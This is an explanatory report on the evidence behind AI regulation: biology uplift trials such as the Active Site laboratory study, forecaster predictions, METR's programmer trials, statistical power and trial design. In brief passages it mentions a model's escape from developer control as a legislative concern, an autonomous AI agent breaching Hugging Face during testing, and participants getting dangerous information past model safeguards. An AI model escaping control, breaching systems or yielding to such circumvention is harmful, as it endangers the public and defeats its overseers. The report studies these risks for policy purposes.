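# Uplift trials, incident data and trend series as evidence for AI regulation

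## What does a regulator have to decide, and what evidence is on offer?

AI regulation is the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much recent lawmaking concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train at great expense. Legislators fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or manipulate the public, or that it could escape its developer's control. The European Union has a binding AI Act. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards, but several states have passed their own laws, and bills were before Congress in late 2026.

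Three kinds of evidence recur in the debate over these rules. Uplift trials are experiments that test whether an AI system helps people do something harmful. Incident data are reports of harm that happened or nearly happened. Trend series track the capability of AI models, or the computing power behind them, over time.

The evidence that reaches American regulators is more mixed. Federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final one. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the commenter cited them. Universities supplied 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did in comments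 of the same length. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a mark of quality, and a preprint may be excellent, but an official who reads one has to judge it without the help of peer review. People also disagree about how much evidence an official should demand before acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much leads to the neglect of some risks.

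### Six regulatory questions

In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and for AI liability rules, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These demands often travel together, but they need different proof. To halt a model, an official needs a forecast about that model. A liability rule needs some way to trace a past harm to whoever caused it. A reporting duty needs neither, only grounds to think that there is something to learn. So it helps to split "should the government regulate AI?" into smaller questions:

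1. Is there a risk worth regulating?
2. Which models or developers should a rule cover?
3. May a developer release this model, and with what safeguards?
4. When must a duty begin?
5. Who pays for a harm that has happened?
6. Is a rule working?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, advises policymakers to look at marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what society already faces from older tools such as search engines. Bioterrorism, for example, can be a grave threat even if AI adds little to it. Regulators also need a standard for how much risk is too much. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology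 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, by contrast, set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk.

Regulators usually use a numerical threshold to decide which developers owe a duty. The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and presumes a systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would vary its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests in another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The computing for training must cost over $100 million, and an operator who offers the system to others must also have earned at least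 $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test may identify the companies on which many people depend, but it is no use for deciding about a release. Read literally, the Act would leave out a new system, however dangerous, because it has no revenue from the previous year. Bommasani and Singer's group observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get capability test results only once the model exists and can measure impact only after deployment.

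Regulators decide on release under ex ante licensing, where a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and under weaker schemes, where the government can step in to stop a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft of the second kind. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would give the government a much narrower power. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Applying this test requires predicting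 harm from a particular model, on that scale and by one of those routes.

A legal duty can begin on a set date or when an event triggers it. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's guide for developers and their business partners. A legislature that picks such a date is guessing what models will be able to do by then. Duties triggered by an event have shorter deadlines. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, and Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

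Ex post liability is the rule that whoever caused a harm must pay for it afterwards. The Senate draft would put AI firms under a duty of care, which is generally a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A court applying such a duty examines one past event and one defendant, so it does not need to know how dangerous AI is on average.

A rule's own definitions can prevent a regulator from answering the last question, whether the rule works. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Their bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The breach began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident.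 If not, an official counting reports under the Act could find none and conclude that there was no problem.

### From computing power to a reported harm

Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, emails tailored to fool a particular recipient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use this case to lay out the steps between an AI system and damage in the world: somebody develops the system, it becomes available, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. For a regulator it is worth adding computing power at the front and a report at the end, and marking the point at which the model makes a person more able than before:

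computing power → capability → uplift → attempt → harm → report

In the phishing case, a developer uses computing power to train a model that can write convincing messages. The criminal uses the model to write better messages than he could have written alone, which is the uplift. Sending them is the attempt. An employee at an arms manufacturer clicks, and the criminal gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. Eventually somebody at the company works out what happened and tells an agency or a journalist.

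Any link can fail. Safeguards (refusals, classifiers that screen requests, limits on who gets access) may stop the criminal from using the capability. Anti-phishing training may stop the emails from working even though the model is no less capable. The company may never notice the theft, may keep quiet about it, or may not know that AI wrote the message.

Trend series measure the first two links. Some track training compute, which Bommasani and colleagues put at roughly fourfold growth a year for the leading models as of 2025. At that pace, the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold in the two years from the start of California's law to the start of 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. Other series track capability itself. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

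Uplift trials measure the middle of the chain by comparing how people perform with and without AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven had AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76, the control arm, had only the internet.

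Incident data cover harm that has already happened. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a machine-learning model to find news reports of AI incidents and compile information on their severity. It relies mostly on press coverage, so it records harms that someone noticed, linked to AI and considered newsworthy.

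Attempts fall into a gap. A trial assigns people a task and so cannot show how many would take it up unasked, and an attempt that fails may leave no report. Yet the number of attempts can matter as much as skill. Murray and colleagues build their risk models from four factors:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose two hundred criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $15 million, and a good trial could detect the change. But if AI instead draws in another two hundred groups without changing the success rate, the same trial would show no uplift, even though the harm doubles to $20 million.

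Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how far results such as benchmark scores should shift each one. They rely on experts because data on realised harm are scarce, so the estimates are only as good as the experts' judgement. But the method requires someone to write down how a test score would translate into harm, a step developers often skip. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (the document in which a developer publishes its test results) contained many measurements of biological capability but did not explain what they meant for real-world risk.

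### Concepts for reading the evidence

Any claim that AI or a rule caused something depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. Examples are what the criminal would have done without the model, how the novice would have done with only a search engine, and what would have happened in the country without the rule. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a particular person, since the same novice cannot both have and not have the AI. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the effect by comparing groups. If chance decides who gets access, the two groups differ in talent and motivation only by luck, so a large enough gap between their results is evidence that the AI made the difference. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the AI and do better because of their motivation.

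Chance can still affect a trial's result, and a confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 without, so the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The method behind such an interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6, a range that a regulator would not learn from the phrase "no significant difference".

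The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues say that low completion rates limited their study's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By a rough calculation, if AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase less than half the time at the usual standard of significance.

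A trial can miss a real danger, which is a false negative, or raise an alarm about something harmless, which is a false positive. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive, so if they tested twenty models that gave no uplift, on average one would appear to give uplift by chance. A stricter standard means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, unless somebody pays for a bigger study. Statistics cannot settle which error is worse, because that depends on how much harm a needless ban or a missed danger would do.

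A different mistake with incident data is to treat a count as a rate. A rate divides the count by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. If reports of AI-assisted fraud double in a year while the relevant use of AI quadruples, the rate of reported fraud has halved. The aviation limit is a rate, with flight hours as its exposure. A count of incidents alone can rise simply because more people use AI or because more journalists write about it.

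*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides validity in uplift trials into three forms. One is construct validity, the match between what a study tests and what the decision is about. For example, five laboratory tasks in a trial may not fairly represent the ability to make a weapon, and exam-style questions in a trend series may not fairly represent useful skill.

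Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference observed in the study. It is weaker when participants in the control group also use AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasionally using AI tools, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, models, tasks and times. That trial ran from June to August 2025, and its participants were mostly undergraduates using the models available then. An official ruling on a late-2026 model has to judge whether the result also holds for that model and the people who might misuse it.

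## What have controlled trials of AI uplift found?

Some of the most careful uplift trials concern biology, and their results depend on the kind of task. Novices with AI answer difficult written biology questions far better than novices with only the internet. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, the people with AI were no more likely to finish the work. An official deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards could cite either result, so it matters how researchers got each one and why they differ.

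### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues recruited its 153 participants around Boston and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models, including the people who would then work without one. An independent statistician randomly assigned each person to a group.

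Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions or teacher, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included items they did not need. The warm-up task was to measure out tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three. In a fifth task, participants measured the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

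The internet group could search the web, read papers and watch videos. The researchers blocked this group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, and kept both groups from messaging anyone for help. The AI group had the same internet access plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, so a regulator can use the results to judge how much help safeguards must block, but the trial did not test whether safeguards would block it.

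Participants knew whether they were using AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Each participant handed in samples under a code name, and staff tested the samples of both groups in mixed batches. After the trial, the researchers lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production, because they had given participants too little starting material to expect the original amount. They still did not know who had used AI, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

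The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, and the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
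| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the result that the researchers had chosen in advance as the main one. The AI group did slightly worse on it, although it was ahead in four of the five individual tasks. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, against nine without it, but only four of those 14 also completed the other core tasks, against five of the nine. Because only nine people finished in total, luck can easily produce such a pattern, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the comparison.

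Cell culture has the largest gap in percentage points, with a P value of 0.059. This means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 5.9% of the time, slightly above the 5% threshold researchers usually use for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, with a P value of 0.025.

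The second comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves people out after random assignment, and AI may have affected who kept coming. For example, if AI stopped weaker participants from giving up, the remaining groups would no longer be alike. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they tested only for a benefit from AI, which makes the 0.05 threshold easier to reach. AI probably did help with cell culture, but someone would have to repeat the trial before we could be confident of it.

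A person who fails a task may still have completed most of it. Hong and colleagues split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step, except the last one in DNA assembly. (Active Site's public summary counts 16 steps out of 17.) A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. The same people take them in order and must pass each one to reach the next, so an early lead carries forward.

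The AI group's lead also depends on how the researchers defined the milestones. For virus production, they had registered a stricter intermediate milestone in advance, and 13.0% of people with AI reached it, compared with 13.2% of those without. Using a statistical model of how far people got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This partial progress matters to a regulator if a real attacker would have more than eight weeks. Someone who gets further in eight weeks with AI might finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to test that.

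### What "no significant difference" leaves open

It is tempting to shorten the main result to "AI does not help novices in the laboratory". The trial was too small to support that, and a power calculation shows by how much. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation is:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% standard of significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power. The terms in square brackets represent the random variation in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people to detect.

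Suppose AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The terms in brackets then come to 0.176 and the squared difference to 0.00436, so the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, but it had 76 and 77. The same calculation implies that groups of 77 can reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to about 22%, more than triple the original rate. A trial of that size would fail to detect a rise to 15% more often than not.

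Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. Novices found the tasks far harder than expected. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

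The trial gives evidence against a very large effect. The upper end of its interval is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which corresponds to about 17% of novices finishing. This is good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models would let a quarter of novices finish. However, an official could not rely on the trial to certify that those models add nothing, since its result is compatible with more than a doubling of the rate.

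The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions to give probabilities for an effect's size. Weak signals from several tasks can add up in this model, which also allows AI to help more with some tasks than with others. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32.

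The estimate of 1.42 is probably the best single guess from the trial, and it suggests that AI helps modestly. But the researchers did this analysis after the fact, and it assumes that the five tasks are similar enough to pool, even though one was a warm-up that most people passed with or without AI. An official who puts 1.42 into a risk model should also run it with 0.74, which means AI reduces novices' successes by about a quarter, and with 2.62, which means AI multiplies them by more than two and a half.

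A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory was even less conclusive. Researchers gave 10 employees with no laboratory experience a genetic-engineering task with common laboratory bacteria. Some had only the internet, and the others also had OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers saw signs that AI helped, but with so few people, only a very large difference could have reached statistical significance.

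### What forecasters had expected

Experts had some reason to expect a big effect. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

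| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they misjudged the novices. They expected almost a third of the internet group to finish, and AI to raise that share by only a third. The superforecasters judged the novices much more accurately but expected AI to double the success rate. Parry and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between such small groups of forecasters.

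The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, they gave a median of 0.7%.

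In their view, then, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of a disaster. The smaller rise in risk makes sense if someone must still want to make a pathogen, obtain the materials and release it. A regulator who got a dramatic result from a new trial would still have to judge those other factors. The people who made this estimate had also just misjudged the trial itself. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have so far risen faster than most forecasters expected.

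### Trials on paper and at a computer

Before the laboratory trial, most public studies with human participants concerned planning and finding information. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published a study in which people planned a biological attack with or without AI, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI reported a trial the same year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was significant. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and RAND's participants used public versions that sometimes refused to help.

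Newer models have produced much larger gains on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report the gain as 4.16 times, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is an odds ratio and somewhat overstates the change in accuracy.

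On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so these results don't establish that AI gives novices a virologist's expertise.

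Most of the benchmarks also used very few people. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI between tasks. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent, but ten people provide little evidence of how much novices vary. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks. Zhang and colleagues assigned those participants at random.

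Participants in one long-form virology task did no better with AI, scoring 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that AI would have helped participants find it. The result is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer. If they are right, some of the uplift on written tasks comes from locating information, and people who already have the right document gain less.

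Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dangerous information past the models' safeguards, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who never mentioned a refusal may have met none, or may have met several and not bothered to write about them. A regulator assessing safeguards would want to know how often the models refused and how often participants got around the refusals.

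Developers also run their own planning trials, and at least one has used them in a release decision. Anthropic had small groups of novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon with and without its models. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift it found was one reason it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In the system card for its later model Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a trial with biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored 0.64 for their written plans on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

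Such a result can justify caution about a model, because experts are the people most able to act on a good plan. But a better score for a plan doesn't show that anyone is better able to carry it out, and the laboratory trial gives reason not to infer one from the other.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies' results. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted from odds into a ratio of success rates, runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, while the laboratory trial's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the two barely overlap. Better models can't explain much of the gap either, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude models from the same period.

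The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, but it fits poorly with the pattern across tasks. Tacit knowledge is the skill people acquire by doing something with their hands and watching others do it. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but a beginner may learn more from seeing it done, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Yet the AI group had its biggest lead in cell culture, which depends heavily on touch and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It finished behind in DNA assembly, even though AI should have helped with the large amount of desk work at the start of that task, when participants had to pick the right pieces and materials from lists.

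The models often seem to have been wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. They also conclude that bad advice was common and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

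Bad advice at one stage can cancel the benefit of good advice at the others. Only 16% of the AI group finished the DNA assembly, so no more than 16% could complete the whole sequence, however much AI helped with the cells and the virus. Benchmark questions, by contrast, are usually scored separately, and a wrong answer to one does not stop anyone from answering the next.

Benchmark questions are also written in advance, often in an expert's vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found that even when the questions were supplied, people using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, and novices using AI scored 25%.

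So the laboratory trial may understate what a more skilled user could do. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at cell culture. That comparison is weak too, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

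A regulator deciding when to require stronger safeguards needs to know how much of the gap comes from poor manual skill and how much from bad advice, because a new model may give better advice but does not improve manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a mid-2025 model that chose the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, where a 2026 model got both right. They also chart a rise in the accuracy of the advice between the two. If bad advice was what held people back at DNA assembly, a repeat of the trial with current models could produce quite different results, and the forecasters' 7% may be too low. Testing this would require observing novices as they try to follow the better advice, which a reanalysis of old transcripts cannot do.

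## How far can the result of an uplift trial be carried?

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. How far officials can rely on them for newer models, or for people with more time or practice than the volunteers had, depends on what the trial's design held fixed and how quickly everything else has changed.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials in fields from biology and cybersecurity to education. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 110 participants is imprecise. If they are split evenly into two groups and AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial will detect the difference only about a third of the time. Many of the problems the researchers described make the measurement even worse.

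### Models that change during a trial

A company can change an AI model, its safety filters or the tools attached to it at any time, and often does so without announcing it, whereas a drug keeps the same formula throughout a clinical trial. One researcher designing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name had stayed the same. If everyone in the AI group gets a change at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If only some participants get it, people in the same group are using different products, and the average result may not apply to any of those products.

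In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair. But participants had so little time left to use them that the trial provides almost no evidence about Opus 4.1 and not much about GPT-5.

The researchers in Paskov's study want developers to guarantee a fixed, labelled version of a model throughout a trial. This requires the developer's cooperation, which a regulator could make a condition of accepting the evidence. However, the longer the trial runs, the less its fixed model resembles the one that people outside the trial are using.

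### Control groups that find AI elsewhere

Patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug unless the researchers give it to them, but members of an uplift trial's control arm can easily break the rules and use a chatbot. This is called contamination, and it makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If three in ten members of the control arm secretly use AI to full effect, the control arm's success rate rises to 13%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and the researchers need more than twice as many participants to detect it.

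Researchers can give participants restricted laptops and monitor what they do on them. Some also offer an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Rewards are harder to get right, because a large bonus for success might make volunteers as determined as a real attacker but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

Even if participants follow the rules, someone has to decide which tools the control arm may use. Excluding AI is hard to define, because programmers had automatic code completion long before they had chatbots, and many search engines now answer in AI-written text. A control arm can also use a rival AI model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the comparison was with Kimi K3, another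 developer's open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The trial involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant, so little can be concluded from it. But the comparison makes sense for a release decision, because releasing Beam adds little danger if Kimi K3 already gives a criminal the same help.

If every developer compares its new model only with the best one already available, large increases in uplift can build up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by a fifth over the last one. No single trial will look alarming, and most would be too small to detect the difference, but after five such releases the success rate is about two and a half times what it was. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A regulator can guard against it by asking for two comparisons, one with the best model already available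 and one with a reference point that stays the same from year to year, such as the internet without AI.

### The programmers who would not work without AI

Keeping that fixed reference point may become difficult, as METR found when it tried to repeat a trial with software developers. In the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from projects they knew well. For most of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. If not, even AI-based code completion was off limits, though search engines were still allowed. The researchers then measured

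change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and got +19%, meaning that the programmers took longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still thought it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason for regulators not to replace trials with surveys of users, since these users were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

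The result was easy to overgeneralize because it came from experts using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they already knew. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools were not useful in general, even though its own research had recently shown AI completing tasks that take a person an hour or two.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, although they appear to show a modest improvement.

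More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

A trial will understate the benefit of AI if programmers enter only the tasks on which AI helps least. Suppose AI cuts the time a programmer needs by 60% on half of her tasks and by 10% on the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 35%, but if she enters only the second half, the trial will find a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Time had also become harder to measure, because programmers often did something else while an AI agent worked.

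METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. More programmers might comply if experiments were shorter and better paid, but such experiments cover less of their normal work. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, but those tasks may suit AI better or worse than real ones. They could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

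Biology trials have so far mostly avoided this problem. Active Site set the tasks, and its novices had no habit of using AI in a laboratory to give up. But as AI becomes a normal way to look things up, people willing to spend eight weeks without it may become an unusual group.

### Users who differ in skill, and who talk to each other

An uplift trial measures a model together with the people using it. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested that a person who had never used a chatbot might get little from one but might succeed after six months of practice. The AI users in the Active Site trial had all taken the same four-hour course, yet their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). Between the second week and the last, they also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became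 more convinced that it would have helped.

If one group happens to contain more skilled AI users, the comparison can be distorted. To prevent this, researchers can test people's skill with AI first and randomise separately within each skill level. Training everyone to a common standard also helps, although the trial then measures uplift only among people with that training.

An uplift trial measures how well people use a model now. An official deciding on a release often needs to know how well people will use the same model after two or three years of practice, and the trial result may be a poor guide to that. This matters most for a model that people can download and keep.

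Participants also learn from each other. If an AI user passes a good idea to someone in the control arm, the gap between the groups narrows, much as it does with contamination. If AI users share ideas only among themselves, the average may still describe people who cooperate in this way, but their results are no longer independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by

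1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster that shares ideas and ρ is the correlation between their results. With clusters of 11 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2, so a trial with 110 people provides about as much information as one with 55 independent people.

Researchers can keep participants apart by recruiting from different places or scheduling the groups at different times. Active Site put its two groups in separate rooms and blocked messaging apps. These measures made the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since people who plan an attack may well work as a team.

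### Results that stay secret

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. When developers do publish a result, they often leave out details that readers need to interpret it. One interviewee complained that readers may not be able to tell from the documents accompanying a new model whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole operation.

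Secrecy can bias the public record as well as shrink it. If researchers withhold the trials that found dangerous uplift, because publishing them might help an attacker, the published trials will make AI look safer than it is. Commercial secrecy could have a similar effect, since a developer has little to gain from publishing a frightening result about its own product.

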